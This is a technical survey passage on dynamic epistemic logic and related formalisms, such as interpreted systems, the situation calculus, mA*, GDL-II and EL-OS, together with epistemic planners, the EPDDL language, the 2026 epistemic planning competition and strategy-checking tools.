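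- Group announcement logic (GAL) has one for "the members of group G can each announce something they know, all at once, so that φ is true afterwards".
- Coalition announcement logic (CAL) adds to this "whatever the other agents announce at the same time".

*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) compares group announcement logic (GAL) and coalition announcement logic (CAL) using an example that works equally well with coins. Anne has seen one coin and Bill another, and this is common knowledge. In both logics, Anne can make sure that Bill learns which way up her coin is. In GAL she can also remain ignorant of his coin by saying nothing, but in CAL she cannot ensure this because Bill may announce what he saw.

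APAL also covers announcements that neither of them could make. An outsider can say "at least one coin shows heads", which deletes one of the four worlds. If Bill says it, he also reveals that his own coin shows heads, since otherwise he could not know it was true.

These logics can distinguish knowing that some announcement works from knowing which one does. In GAL, "a knows that it can make φ true" allows a different announcement at each world a considers possible, while "agent a can make an announcement after which it knows φ" requires a single announcement that works at all those worlds.

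A group can always merge a series of its announcements into a single joint announcement with the same effect. But in secret communication problems like the Russian card problem, Alice should speak only if she knows that Eve will remain ignorant. Ågotnes and colleagues give this requirement as the reason some protocols need more than two steps.

Whether opponents speak at the same time or afterwards also matters. Researchers had conjectured that CAL's operator means the same as "G can make an announcement such that φ is true whatever the others announce next". Van Ditmarsch describes a counterexample in which the others can prevent G from succeeding only if they speak at the same time as G. G's announcement deletes worlds that the others would need to describe the difference between two of the remaining worlds, so they can achieve less by replying later.

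Whether a formula is true in some model is undecidable for all three logics with at least two agents, and decidable with one. Ågotnes and colleagues proved this for CAL and reduced the number of agents in the proofs for APAL and GAL from five to two. But finding out what a group can achieve in a given situation only requires checking a formula in a given finite model. This is PSPACE-complete for all three logics, the same class as for DEL games with public announcements.

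The first problem also becomes decidable if the operator ranges only over announcements about facts. It is decidable too in a logic by Hales whose operator ranges over all event models that leave facts unchanged, including private announcements. An algorithm can take a goal formula and construct an event model that achieves the goal whenever any event model can. Epistemic planning is undecidable even though its actions come from a finite list, because the planner has to achieve the goal by combining those actions.

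None of these three logics lets agents change facts, so they cannot describe a game in which someone turns the coin.

### What DEL games add and what they assume

An event model makes it easier than a game graph does to specify who observes each event, and to add or change an event without rebuilding the game. It also makes useful special cases easier to detect. For example, an algorithm can check whether all the events are announcements and, if they are, use the PSPACE method instead of the EXPTIME method for public actions in general.

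The size of the initial epistemic model limits this advantage, because the bounds for public events assume that the modeller lists every world. This is practical for the Russian card problem, which has 140 possible deals, but not for bridge, which has more than 10^28. The PSPACE bound for teams also assumes a single starting world, so it does not cover players who must know that their strategy wins.

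DEL games are synchronous, meaning that every agent knows how many events have taken place, even if it cannot tell which ones. Pinchinat describes this as a major feature of the DEL setting. If agent a may peek without agent b noticing, the modeller has to include an event in which nothing happens, and b still knows that a turn has passed. The framework therefore does not directly describe players who lose track of how many moves others have made.

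Knowledge in these games also does not depend on the players' strategies, so player a learns nothing from a signal like b's cough if the rules allow b to cough in either case. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses Hanabi to show what this leaves out. On explicit graphs with hierarchical information, LTLK goals are decidable if knowledge does not depend on strategies and undecidable if it does. Maubert and colleagues therefore expect that their own result for propositional actions would probably also fail if knowledge depended on strategies.

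Finally, DEL games divide the players into two strictly opposed teams. This suits a team that needs a guarantee against any behaviour, but *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) argues that it is usually too cautious, because an environment tends to pursue its own interests instead of trying to defeat the system. Its alternative adds an epistemic model in which each world specifies a strategy for every player, then checks whether the system meets its specification whenever the players are rational and this is common knowledge. A team might have a strategy that succeeds under this assumption even if none succeeds against an opponent trying to defeat it.

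## Other formalisms for knowledge and action

DEL starts from one epistemic model and computes later ones from event models. Some other formalisms take every possible course of events as given, while others derive what agents know from short statements about who sees what. This choice affects how easily a modeller can describe agents who forget, lose track of time or miss an action, and how hard it is to compute a plan.

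### Starting from whole histories

In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi describe agents by means of interpreted systems. An interpreted system is a set of runs, each of which is one complete course of events. At each moment, a run specifies the state of the environment and a local state for each agent, which contains the information that agent has. Knowledge follows from the local states:

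a knows φ at a moment of a run if and only if φ is true at every moment of every run where a has the same local state.

Suppose agent a has peeked at the coin while agent b watched. Agent a's local state is "saw heads", which occurs only when the coin shows heads, so a knows that the coin shows heads. Agent b's local state is "saw a peek", which also occurs in runs where the coin shows tails.

The modeller decides what agents remember by choosing their local states. An agent whose local state records all its observations has perfect recall, and one whose local state contains only the current observation is memoryless. If the local state includes the time on a shared clock, the agent always knows how much time has passed.

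Epistemic temporal logic, which Parikh and Ramanujam introduced, models the same situations using histories, which are finite sequences of events. A model specifies which histories can occur and which of them each agent cannot tell apart.

### Which histories DEL can generate

Repeated product update also produces histories. In the coin example, the world ((w1, h), !) records that the coin showed heads and that agent *a* peeked and then made an announcement. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) determines exactly which history models can arise in this way.

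DEL can be extended with a protocol, which lists the sequences of events that may occur. The rules of a conversation, for example, may forbid people to repeat themselves. If the protocol can differ from one starting world to another, DEL can generate a history model exactly when the model meets four conditions.

- Synchrony: if a cannot tell h from h′, they contain the same number of events.
- Perfect recall: if a cannot tell he from h′f, then a could not tell h from h′ either.
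- Local no miracles: suppose a cannot tell h from h′, and that in some situation connected to h by a chain of arrows, a could not tell e from f. Then a cannot tell he from h′f.
- Propositional stability: events change no facts. This condition is unnecessary if updates have postconditions.

Synchrony fails if agent b falls asleep without a clock and, on waking, cannot tell whether agent a has peeked or nothing has happened. Perfect recall fails if agent a looks at the coin and then forgets what it saw. The histories "heads, look, forget" and "tails, look, forget" then look the same to agent a, although "heads, look" and "tails, look" did not. Product update cannot produce such forgetting, because it links two new worlds only if the old ones were linked.

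The following example violates "no miracles". Agent a holds up a red card if the coin shows heads and a green one if it shows tails. Agent b can tell red from green only when wearing contact lenses, and a does not know whether b is wearing them. Agent a's uncertainty connects the situations with and without lenses. Since the colours look alike to b without lenses, the condition requires them to look alike with lenses too, so b could never learn anything from the card. To describe the case correctly in DEL, the modeller must split "a holds up red" into two events, one for when b is wearing lenses and one for when b is not, and do the same for green.

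In the proof, van Benthem and colleagues recover an event model from a set of histories by collecting the events that occur in a given round. They link two events for an agent a if a cannot distinguish some pair of histories ending in those events. Perfect recall then ensures that product update produces every link in the original model, and "no miracles" ensures that it produces no others. Perfect recall also corresponds to the "if" half of the reduction axiom for knowledge, and "no miracles" to the "only if" half.

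If the protocol is the same at every starting world, the histories also meet the condition that whether an event can happen depends only on the facts and on what the agents know. Suppose a presses one of two buttons, b cannot see which, and a bell can ring later only if a pressed the left one. If no fact in the model records which button a pressed, the two histories violate the condition, because they agree on all facts and all knowledge but differ on whether the bell can ring. When the protocol is the same at every starting world, the theorem also needs a finiteness assumption, because otherwise there may be no finite precondition that describes when an event can happen.

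A protocol can forbid agents from making some true statements, so hearing a statement can reveal more than its content, as with b's cough. The usual reduction axioms for public announcements fail here, and van Benthem and colleagues replace them with axioms that refer to what agents may announce instead of what is true.

### Does DEL require a shared clock?

In *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel argue that synchrony is a property of this translation into histories, not of DEL itself. In their own translation, an agent cannot tell a history from the same history with one more event if that event leaves the agent's information unchanged.

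Take the event in which a may or may not peek and b cannot tell which. The first occurrence changes b's information because b no longer knows that a is ignorant. A second occurrence leaves b's information the same, so on the new translation b cannot tell whether the event has happened once or twice. This is right if b sees nothing, but wrong if b sees a enter the room a second time. The event model is the same in both cases, so Dégremont and colleagues add a "clock tick" function that specifies which agents notice that time has passed.

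This addition does not cover every lapse of attention. If agents have S5 knowledge, they can miss an event only if they already considered its effects possible, so agent b would still notice the first possible peek. Dégremont and colleagues call this a severe restriction for realistic systems in which agents make private observations. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) instead adds links between earlier and later moments to the models, and identifies the conditions under which an update preserves synchrony or perfect recall.

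Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi prove in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* that synchrony alone makes no further formulas valid. Synchrony and perfect recall together make valid a law that planners often take for granted: if agent a knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment a will know φ.

### Programs that test what an agent knows

Interpreted systems also give meaning to knowledge-based programs, whose instructions depend on what an agent knows. Each of the muddy children could follow this one: "If you know that your forehead is muddy, answer yes; otherwise answer no." The program is short and makes clear why the children answer as they do, but a computer cannot execute the test directly. A programmer has to replace it with a test on the local state, such as "If you see m muddy foreheads and everyone has answered no to the first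 m questions, answer yes to the next."

This replacement is correct only if the other children also follow the program. In general, what an agent knows depends on which runs are possible. The possible runs depend on the program, and the program's tests depend on what the agents know. An ordinary program implements a knowledge-based program if it takes the actions that the knowledge-based program prescribes when the knowledge tests are evaluated over the ordinary program's own runs. A knowledge-based program may have one implementation, several or none.

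Suppose the coin shows tails, a can see it, and only a can turn it over. Agent a acts once, following one of these programs:

1. If you know that the coin will never show heads, turn it over; otherwise leave it.
2. If you know that the coin will show heads at some time, turn it over; otherwise leave it.

Nothing implements the first program. If *a* leaves the coin, it never shows heads and *a* knows this, so *a* should have turned it. If *a* turns the coin, it does show heads, so the test was false and *a* should have left it. The second program has two implementations, because turning the coin and leaving it are each consistent with the test.

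Tests about the future cause the trouble. Fagin and colleagues show that if the tests concern only the present and past and the agents share a clock, there is exactly one implementation, which can be constructed step by step. DEL avoids the circularity because the current epistemic model already determines whether each precondition is true.

A unique implementation may still take a lot of computation to run. To evaluate the tests, a single agent with perfect recall has to keep track of its knowledge set, which can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the system.

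### The situation calculus

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy proposed in the 1960s, describes actions with axioms in first-order logic. A situation is the result of a sequence of actions, so do(peek, s) is the situation that results from peeking in s. Raymond Reiter introduced successor state axioms, one for each changeable fact, to solve the frame problem. For example, the coin shows heads after an action if it showed tails and the action turned it, or if it showed heads and the action did not turn it.

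Robert Moore added knowledge as a relation between situations, and Scherl and Levesque gave this relation its own successor state axiom in 1993. After an action, the agent keeps only those situations it considered possible before in which the action could take place and its senses would have given the same result. It then considers possible the situations that the action produces from these. If a peeks while b watches, the sensing condition applies only to a, so only a learns how the coin lies. Regression translates questions about later situations into questions about the initial one, much as reduction axioms do in DEL.

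The original axiom covers a single agent who always knows which action has occurred. Versions for several agents need further conditions to specify who notices what. Because the language is first-order, it can describe any number of objects, as in "a knows which box contains the coin". Standard DEL is propositional and needs a separate fact for each box. However, first-order reasoning is undecidable in general, even without planning.

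*Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) adds first-order descriptions to event models. In one example, an agent moves from one room to another, and agents who are in neither room believe that nothing is happening. A single condition on an arrow between two events expresses this for all agents.

### An action language with three kinds of observer

The action language mA* makes this kind of description even simpler. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) call it mA+ in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* and introduce it with a story about three agents and a coin in a locked box. Agent A, who has the key, wants to find out whether the coin shows heads or tails and to let B know that A knows, without C finding out. A can do this by distracting C, signalling to B to look at the box, then opening it and peeking. The first two steps matter only because they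 change who will observe the later ones.

In mA*, a peek at the coin under the cup needs only three statements:

```
peek determines heads
a observes peek
b aware_of peek if looking_b
```

The first means that full observers of the peek learn whether the coin shows heads. The second makes agent a a full observer. The third makes agent b a partial observer if b is looking, so b learns that a has looked but not what a saw. Otherwise b believes that nothing has happened.

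A planner using ordinary event models would need separate models for the open peek and the secret one. With ten other agents, each of whom may or may not be looking, it would need 1,024. Baral and colleagues object that this makes it hard to search for plans, and that research on DEL had neglected how the state of the world determines who observes an action. *Logic Programming for Finding Models in the Logics of Knowledge* (2010) uses an earlier version of the language, which lists the observers in each action's description. The 2015 version determines them from the current state, so a planner can choose to distract someone as one of its actions.

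The epistemic models can grow large even when their descriptions are short. In the story of the locked box, the model grows from two worlds to 32 in four actions, because each updated model includes a copy of the old one to represent what agents unaware of the action believe.

Baral and colleagues also show how to build, for each action and set of observers, an event model with an equivalent result. The language is thus a shorthand for some event models but not all, because it requires that those who observe an action know how everyone else observes it. It cannot describe b secretly watching in a mirror while a believes that nobody has noticed.

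The shorthand can also give wrong results when agents are unsure who is looking. The 2015 definition takes each agent's status at the actual world and applies it at every other world. Suppose a peeks without knowing that b is looking. Afterward, a is certain that b knows a has looked, yet still considers it possible that b was not looking. As in DEL, a full observer who starts with a false belief about the coin also ends up with no accessible worlds.

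### Game rules that state what players see

The Game Description Language (GDL) was designed for general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. Its extension GDL-II adds chance moves and hidden information. The rules say who the players are, which moves are legal, how moves change the position and, with the keyword "sees", what each player perceives. For the peek, two rules are enough ("<=" means "if"):

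```
sees(a, heads)     <= does(a, peek), true(heads)
sees(b, a_peeked)  <= does(a, peek), true(watching(b))
```

If the coin shows tails, a perceives nothing after peeking. Since a knows that it peeked, it can infer tails.

In GDL-II, the modeller does not have to specify what anyone knows. *Strategic and Epistemic Reasoning for the Game Description Language GDL-II* (Ruan and Thielscher, 2012) explains that a player cannot tell two courses of play apart if they have the same length and the player made the same moves and perceived the same things in both. A player's moves and perceptions serve as a local state, with synchrony and perfect recall built in. If a peeks while b is not watching, and a could have waited instead, b cannot tell which a did. In mA*, b would wrongly believe that nothing had happened.

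Ruan and Thielscher connect these rules with ATEL, the epistemic version of ATL. They translate the rules of a game into both a game model and an ATEL formula, and prove that the two translations agree. Checking ATEL formulas is decidable here, because the games used in general game playing always end after finitely many moves.

They also require uniform strategies, which avoids the original flaw in ATEL. But they evaluate a strategy only from the actual position, so their definition expresses objective ability. In their version of the card game that illustrated the flaw, the player cannot guarantee a win before the deal but counts as able to win after it.

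GDL-III adds a keyword for knowledge, so that rules can depend on what players know, as preconditions can in DEL. *Game Description Language and Dynamic Epistemic Logic Compared* (Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2018) identifies large parts of GDL-III and DEL that can be translated into each other while keeping the same sequences of actions legal. GDL-III is often easier to write, while DEL explicitly represents what agents know at each moment.

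### Knowledge computed from what agents see

Some logics go further and drop the epistemic model altogether. In the logic EL-OS, Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, treat "a sees whether p", written S_a p, as a fact like any other. Such facts can be nested, so S_b S_a p means that b sees whether a sees whether p. A state is a list of the facts that are true, and a's knowledge of p follows from it:

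K_a p is true if and only if p and S_a p are both true.

Before anyone looks under the cup, b knows that a has not looked, so S_b S_a heads is already true. The open peek therefore only makes S_a heads true. Because b still sees whether a sees the coin, b now knows that a knows how it lies. If b cannot tell whether a peeked, the action must also make S_b S_a heads false. The logic cannot describe b's mistaken belief that a has not looked, because its agents have S5 knowledge.

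Cooper and colleagues show that every formula about knowledge reduces to a formula without knowledge operators. For example, K_a K_b p is equivalent to the conjunction of p, S_a p, S_b p and S_a S_b p. A planner can therefore treat the task as a classical planning problem, and deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial memory. They apply this reduction to the gossip problem, in which each agent has a secret and a telephone call lets two agents share all the secrets they know.

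The reduction relies on the strong assumption that an agent who knows "p or q" must know p or know q, unless the statement is trivially true. An agent therefore cannot know that two coins lie the same way up without knowing which way up each lies. The logic cannot represent the muddy children after their father's announcement, when Alice knows that Bob knows that one of them is muddy, but not which of them he knows to be muddy. It also lacks common knowledge, so the modeller has to list nested facts about who sees what, up to the depth the task needs.

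Seeing whether a fact holds also differs from remembering whether it held. If a has peeked and b later turns the coin under the cup, S_a heads remains true unless b's action removes it, so a would know the coin's new side. The modeller must therefore specify when an agent loses track of a fact. The same method lets an action make an agent forget, which product update cannot do.

### General event models or shorter descriptions

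The table compares the formalisms by what the modeller supplies and what an algorithm can then compute.

| Formalism | Input | How it describes observation | Time and memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted systems, epistemic temporal logic | all runs or histories, or a machine that generates them | local states, or relations between histories | chosen by the modeller | depends on that choice; team strategies are undecidable with perfect recall |
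| DEL | an epistemic model and event models | arrows between events | perfect recall and, on the usual reading, synchrony | plan existence is undecidable in general, decidable for propositional actions |
| Situation calculus | first-order axioms | conditions on what each agent senses | perfect recall | undecidable in general |
| mA* | short statements about actions and observers | full, partial or no awareness | as in DEL | plan existence is decidable if nobody is unaware of an action and all changes of fact are public |
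| GDL-II | rules of a game | "sees" rules | perfect recall and synchrony | ATEL formulas are decidable for games that must end |
| EL-OS | facts, including who sees what | "sees" facts | only what the current facts record | plan existence is in PSPACE |

The main argument for DEL is that an event model can describe any combination of observation, suspicion and error, including what agents think others have noticed. The shorter languages are easier to use because they exclude some of these combinations. They work well for a gossip problem, where agents either know a secret or do not, but poorly for a puzzle that depends on partial information.

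A working group at a 2017 seminar, whose report Bolander edited with three others, said the weakness of event models is that they don't separate types of action from particular occurrences. Announcing something is one type of action, whoever is listening, but DEL uses different event models for public and private announcements. The group proposed keeping event models and attaching conditions to their arrows, such as "b is not watching", so that a single model covers every audience. EPDDL, the input language for the planning competition, also describes an action's type separately from who observes it.

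The group warned that this only moves the complexity into the epistemic model, which now has to record who is watching whom. The case where b sees a speaking but has no idea what about also remained awkward, because an event model needs an event for everything a might be saying, possibly infinitely many. In GDL-III, one rule can give b just the information that a has spoken.

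## Planners and model checkers in practice

Building an epistemic planner involves the same choice between general event models and shorter descriptions. Some planners store whole epistemic models and search through them. Others turn beliefs into ordinary facts for a classical planner. Still others store only the state of the world and compute agents' beliefs when a goal or precondition refers to them.

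### Searching through epistemic models

Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) introduced EFP, a planner that reads problems in the action language mA* and can handle common knowledge and beliefs nested to any depth. Its successor, EFP 2.0, uses the breadth-first search described earlier. After each action, it merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas and discards the resulting model if the search has already reached it.

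To find the worlds it can merge, a planner first groups worlds that agree on every basic fact. It then splits any group in which some worlds have an arrow for a given agent into a particular group and others do not. It repeats this until no group needs splitting, then merges each group into a single world.

Suppose a may or may not peek at the coin, b cannot tell, and this happens twice. Product update gives four worlds after the first occasion and eight after the second, four with heads and four with tails. In one of the heads worlds, a has never looked and still considers tails possible. In the other three, a has looked at least once and knows that the coin shows heads, so these three can be merged into one. The tails worlds reduce in the same way. The result is the same four-world model as after the first occasion, so the search discards it.

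Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) shrink the models further in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*. Their planner, DAEDALUS, keeps only what can affect the truth of formulas up to a chosen depth b. It takes d nested operators to reach a world d steps from the actual one, so the smaller model needs to represent that world correctly only to depth b − d. In the attack problem, the world where the general has not decided to attack is n + 1 steps away after n deliveries. Once n reaches b, that world can't affect the truth of any formula of depth b. If we ignore the facts about the messenger, the chain then shrinks to a single world.

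The smaller model can give the wrong truth value for deeper formulas, so the planner records the depth to which each model is reliable. This depth stays at b as long as shrinking loses no information. After the first loss, every action reduces it by the depth of the action's deepest precondition or postcondition, and the planner abandons a branch when the remaining depth is less than the goal's depth. If it finds no plan, it starts again with b + 1. DAEDALUS outperformed EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks.

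These planners can represent partial information, such as knowing that two coins lie the same way up. They have more trouble with agents who revise their beliefs, because product update can leave an agent with false beliefs no accessible worlds. EFP 2.0 allows false announcements only if they do not contradict what the listeners already believe.

### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) translate an epistemic problem into a classical one so that existing classical planners can solve it. They plan from one agent's point of view and allow only beliefs that are chains of "i believes" and "i considers it possible" ending in a fact or its negation, such as "b believes that a considers heads possible". The modeller limits the length of the chains, and the compiler turns every possible chain into an ordinary true-or-false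 fact.

The classical planner does not know how these facts are related, so the compiler adds further effects to each action. Suppose b believes that the coin shows tails, and a persuades b that it shows heads. The modeller writes only the effect "b believes heads". The compiler then adds these:

- "b considers tails possible" becomes false, because it contradicts the new belief.
- "b considers heads possible" becomes true, because it follows from the new belief.
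- "b believes tails" becomes false, because it contradicts "b considers heads possible".

This method avoids the collapse that can follow a false belief in DEL, because the update deletes whatever contradicts the new belief before adding it. Another rule covers uncertain effects. For example, b may believe tails and accept a's claim that the coin shows heads only if b trusts a. If the planning agent does not know whether b trusts a, it stops assuming that b believes tails but does not assume that b now believes heads.

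The drawback is that beliefs cannot contain "or". An agent cannot believe that two coins lie the same way up without believing which way up each one lies, unless the modeller adds a separate fact for "the same way up" and maintains it by hand. Muise and colleagues accept the restriction because most classical planners do not support "or" even for ordinary facts.

The number of facts also grows quickly with depth. Muise and colleagues measured this growth on the Corridor problem. Agents in this problem walk between rooms and make true or false announcements, which are heard by agents in the same room and the neighbouring rooms. Each solved problem in the table has a plan of eight actions.

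| Agents | Depth of nesting | Facts after compilation | Time to compile | Time to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 s | 0.03 s |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 s | 0.68 s |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 s | 3.33 s |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776 s | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | out of memory | | |

From depth 3 to depth 5, each added level multiplies the number of facts by about twice the number of agents, because a longer chain can begin with any agent and either operator. Muise and colleagues reply that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2. At these depths, the planner solved all 20 simulated rescue problems, in which three or four agents searched rooms for survivors and decided what to tell one another. Each problem took under 30 seconds, including compilation, and the longest plan had 73 actions.

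*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents that must reason about what others know, uses compilation to check that its tasks have solutions. In one task, agent 0 must come to know that agent 1 knows that a bowl is on a table. The compiler replaces this goal with an ordinary fact. Agent 1 can send only two messages, so the compiler supplies two copies of the message-sending action.

### Depth against length of plan

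Muise and colleagues compared their planner with EFP 2.0 on the Grapevine problem. Each agent starts with a secret. Agents move between rooms and tell others in the same room what they believe, or lie about it. EFP 2.0 can represent the problem because listeners adopt a belief only if they have no opinion on it yet. All the problems in the table have four agents, and each planner had an hour and 32 GB of memory.

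| Conditions in the goal | Depth | Compilation | EFP 2.0 | EFP 2.0 without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 s | 39.40 s | 0.67 s |
| 4 | 1 | 0.47 s | 2,698 s | 100.22 s |
| 8 | 1 | 0.46 s | out of time | not reported |
| 2 | 2 | 9.28 s | 48.43 s | 0.91 s |
| 4 | 2 | 9.26 s | 3,413 s | 14.37 s |
| 8 | 2 | 9.76 s | out of time | not reported |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 makes compilation about 20 times slower but affects EFP 2.0 much less. Larger goals need longer plans, which hardly affect the compiled version, but breadth-first search soon fails to find them. The last column shows that part of EFP 2.0's disadvantage came from facts irrelevant to the goal. After the researchers removed these by hand, EFP 2.0 was ten times faster than compilation on the easiest depth-2 problem. With eight agents, EFP 2.0 ran out of memory, while the compiled version, on a weaker machine,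 took up to ten minutes at depth 2.

The planner MEPK stores beliefs as formulas in a special normal form, which lets it represent beliefs with "or". It can also handle lies. Muise and colleagues tried it on the smallest Grapevine problem, which takes under 100 lines in their own input language but more than 12,000 when translated for MEPK. MEPK ran out of memory within seconds. They do not consider this a fair test, because the translation spells out many inferences that MEPK normally makes itself. In *Heuristic Strategies for Accelerating Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Fang and Lin propose two strategies to improve MEPK's search.

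### Working out beliefs from what agents see

Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky developed a method that stores neither epistemic models nor lists of beliefs. The planner keeps track of one actual state, which gives each variable a value, such as "coin = heads". For each agent the modeller supplies a function that takes a state and returns the part of it the agent can see. To check whether b knows that a knows that the coin shows heads, the planner does the following:

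1. Apply b's function to the state, which gives the part that b sees.
2. Apply a's function to the result, which gives the part that b sees a seeing.
3. Check whether this part includes "coin = heads".

After the open peek, b's part of the state does not include the coin, so the answer is no. Each level of nesting takes one more function call. The planner evaluates only the formulas it needs, so it does not have to generate a list of nested beliefs in advance.

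The planner also uses the history to work out what agents believe. An agent assumes that a variable it cannot see still has the value it had when the agent last saw it. In the Sally-Ann test, Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so she believes it is still there. The modeller does not need an event model to describe her false belief.

This assumption gives poor results when things change on their own. An agent that watched a train leave the station would keep believing that the train was just outside. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2026) let agents use their past observations to predict how a variable changes. They prove that the resulting beliefs still satisfy the principles of KD45, and show on a version of Grapevine that agents can reason about one another's beliefs about changing values.

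A partial state can only record the values of particular variables, so this method has the same difficulty with partial information as the logic EL-OS. For example, an agent cannot know that two unseen coins lie the same way up unless the modeller adds a variable for this.

### Learning which models are close to the goal

Breadth-first search treats all models at the same search depth alike, whereas classical planners usually rely on a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Le and colleagues also built PG-EFP, which estimates this distance from a planning graph, a structure classical planners use for the same purpose. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a graph neural network to make the estimate. Such a network suits the task because an epistemic model is itself a graph, with worlds as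 nodes and the agents' arrows as labelled edges.

Their planner produces training data by exploring small problems to a fixed depth, skipping some branches at random. Whenever it finds a goal state, it works backwards and labels each earlier model with its distance to the nearest goal. A single run can yield tens of thousands of examples. The network takes a model and an encoding of the goal as input. It repeatedly combines each node's data with that of its neighbours, then averages the results over all nodes to predict the distance.

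The planner, called deep, next expands the model with the lowest sum of predicted distance and number of actions taken so far. It solved 75 of 79 problems using this sum, but only 49 using predicted distance alone. Counting the actions already taken keeps the search from following a wrong prediction too far.

Briglia and colleagues compared this method with breadth-first search on 66 problems outside the training data, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. They trained a separate network for each domain, using only problems from that domain. The last three rows are averages over the middle half of the results.

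| | Learned heuristic | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 | 61 |
| Models expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.00 s | 0.92 s |
| Length of plan | 7 | 6 |

The heuristic greatly reduces the number of models the planner expands, but evaluating the network takes enough time to cancel the gain. Briglia and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which evaluates one model at a time instead of in batches. They treat the number of expanded models as the main result because it does not depend on how the planner is implemented.

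Besides being slow to evaluate, the learned heuristic can guide the search poorly. On Grapevine it solved 8 of 12 problems, while breadth-first search solved 10. Valid plans are rare there, and problems that look alike can need very different plans, so small errors in the heuristic's estimate mislead the search.

A network trained on two domains and tested on all of them solved 55 of 59 problems, as many as breadth-first search. It expanded fewer models (288 versus 389) but took about three times as long. In a separate comparison on 75 problems, the network solved 64, while four hand-designed heuristics each solved between 37 and 62. These heuristics solved quite different sets of problems, so Briglia and colleagues suggest running several heuristics in parallel.

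### A common input language

Muise and colleagues wrote the same Grapevine problem in three languages to compare three planners. Burigana and Fabiano (2022) proposed the Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language (EPDDL) to make this unnecessary, and the official guide followed in January 2026. (The input language of MEPK has the same abbreviation but is a different language.)

A classical planning problem usually comes in two parts. The domain describes the kinds of action, and the problem gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. EPDDL adds a library of action types, such as public announcements and semi-private sensing, which many domains can share. Each type is an abstract event model that specifies how the events look to different groups of observers. For the open peek, the domain would classify peeking as semi-private sensing and specify what agent a learns from it and who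 belongs to which group.

The library also determines which part of DEL a problem uses. Developers can therefore declare that a planner handles only public announcements, and researchers can compare it with more general planners on the problems that both accept. Burigana and Fabiano designed the language to cover all of DEL, including problems that no algorithm can always solve.

### The 2026 competition

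The first International Epistemic Planning Competition took place at the ICAPS planning conference in Dublin in summer 2026. Its organisers, Burigana and Fabiano, supplied a toolkit called plank, which translates EPDDL into a simpler format, contains a basic breadth-first planner, and checks plans by executing them. Planners that do not use DEL could also enter if they translated the problems into their own format.

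The Epistemic Planning Competition had basic, intermediate and hard levels. According to the International Planning Competition's *Call for Domains*, problems at the first two levels had to use fixed libraries of action types, while those at the hard level could use custom ones. Teams could propose domains, and the organisers accepted that this would give them some advantage on those domains. In *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC*, Burigana (2026) asked teams to submit source code by April 30, and the organisers planned to run it in May and June on problems the teams had not seen.

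The competition judged planners first on the number of problems they solved correctly, then on coverage, the range of problems they could handle, and then on time and memory. A planner had to return a sequence of actions, or the word "null" if it found none, so the competition did not test policies that branch on what an agent observes. The toolkit can confirm that a plan works, but it cannot confirm in this way that a problem has no solution.

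Halim Djerroud's planner DEPTH ("DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics") came second in the competition, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement from Djerroud's university, UVSQ, near Paris. The announcement describes DEPTH as a heuristic search planner for DEL but does not give scores or name the winner. The organisers had promised to release the planners, problems and data afterwards, but as of early December 2026 the full list of entrants, the winner and the coverage figures do not appear to be public. Without them, we cannot tell how far DEPTH improves on EFP 2.0 or on compilation.

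### Tools that look for strategies

A planner can stop at the first sequence of actions that reaches the goal, while a strategy checker has to find a uniform strategy that succeeds whatever the opponents do, or show that none exists.

MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compressed graphs of yes-or-no tests on a system's variables. A small diagram can represent a very large set of states. The main difficulty remains, because MCMAS still has to go through the uniform strategies, as Jamroga and Kurpiewski point out. An agent with three actions and 20 different observations has 3^20 memoryless strategies, or about 3.5 billion, even if the game has only a few dozen states. The extension MCMAS-SLK checks formulas of a version of Strategy Logic with knowledge operators, also for memoryless strategies. The prototype SMC explores strategies over a limited number of steps and calls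 MCMAS to check them.

Another prototype, STV, offers two ways to avoid trying every strategy. One is approximation, which replaces the formula with two that are easier to check. The first tests whether the agent could win with perfect information. If not, the answer is no. The second tests a stricter condition that guarantees a uniform winning strategy. If it holds, the answer is yes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

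The other is a search method called DominoDFS, which builds a strategy piece by piece and discards pieces that are worse than others. Suppose a drone can cross a square in two ways. The first may leave it at A or B, and the second always leaves it at A. Any continuation that wins from both A and B also wins from A alone, so the search can drop the first way.

In Jamroga and Kurpiewski's tests, DominoDFS, a direct search, ran out of time on random games with 100 or more positions. Their own method succeeded in some drone games with about 31,000 positions. It changes part of a strategy only if the change reduces the number of conflicts without widening the range of outcomes, or narrows the range without adding conflicts.

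### Robots

A robot has to build its epistemic model from what its sensors detect. Bolander describes a two-layer robot in which deep neural networks turn sensor data into symbolic descriptions of what is happening, and a DEL planner uses these descriptions to update the model and choose actions. The networks have to detect who was present and who was watching, which would otherwise be part of the modeller's work.

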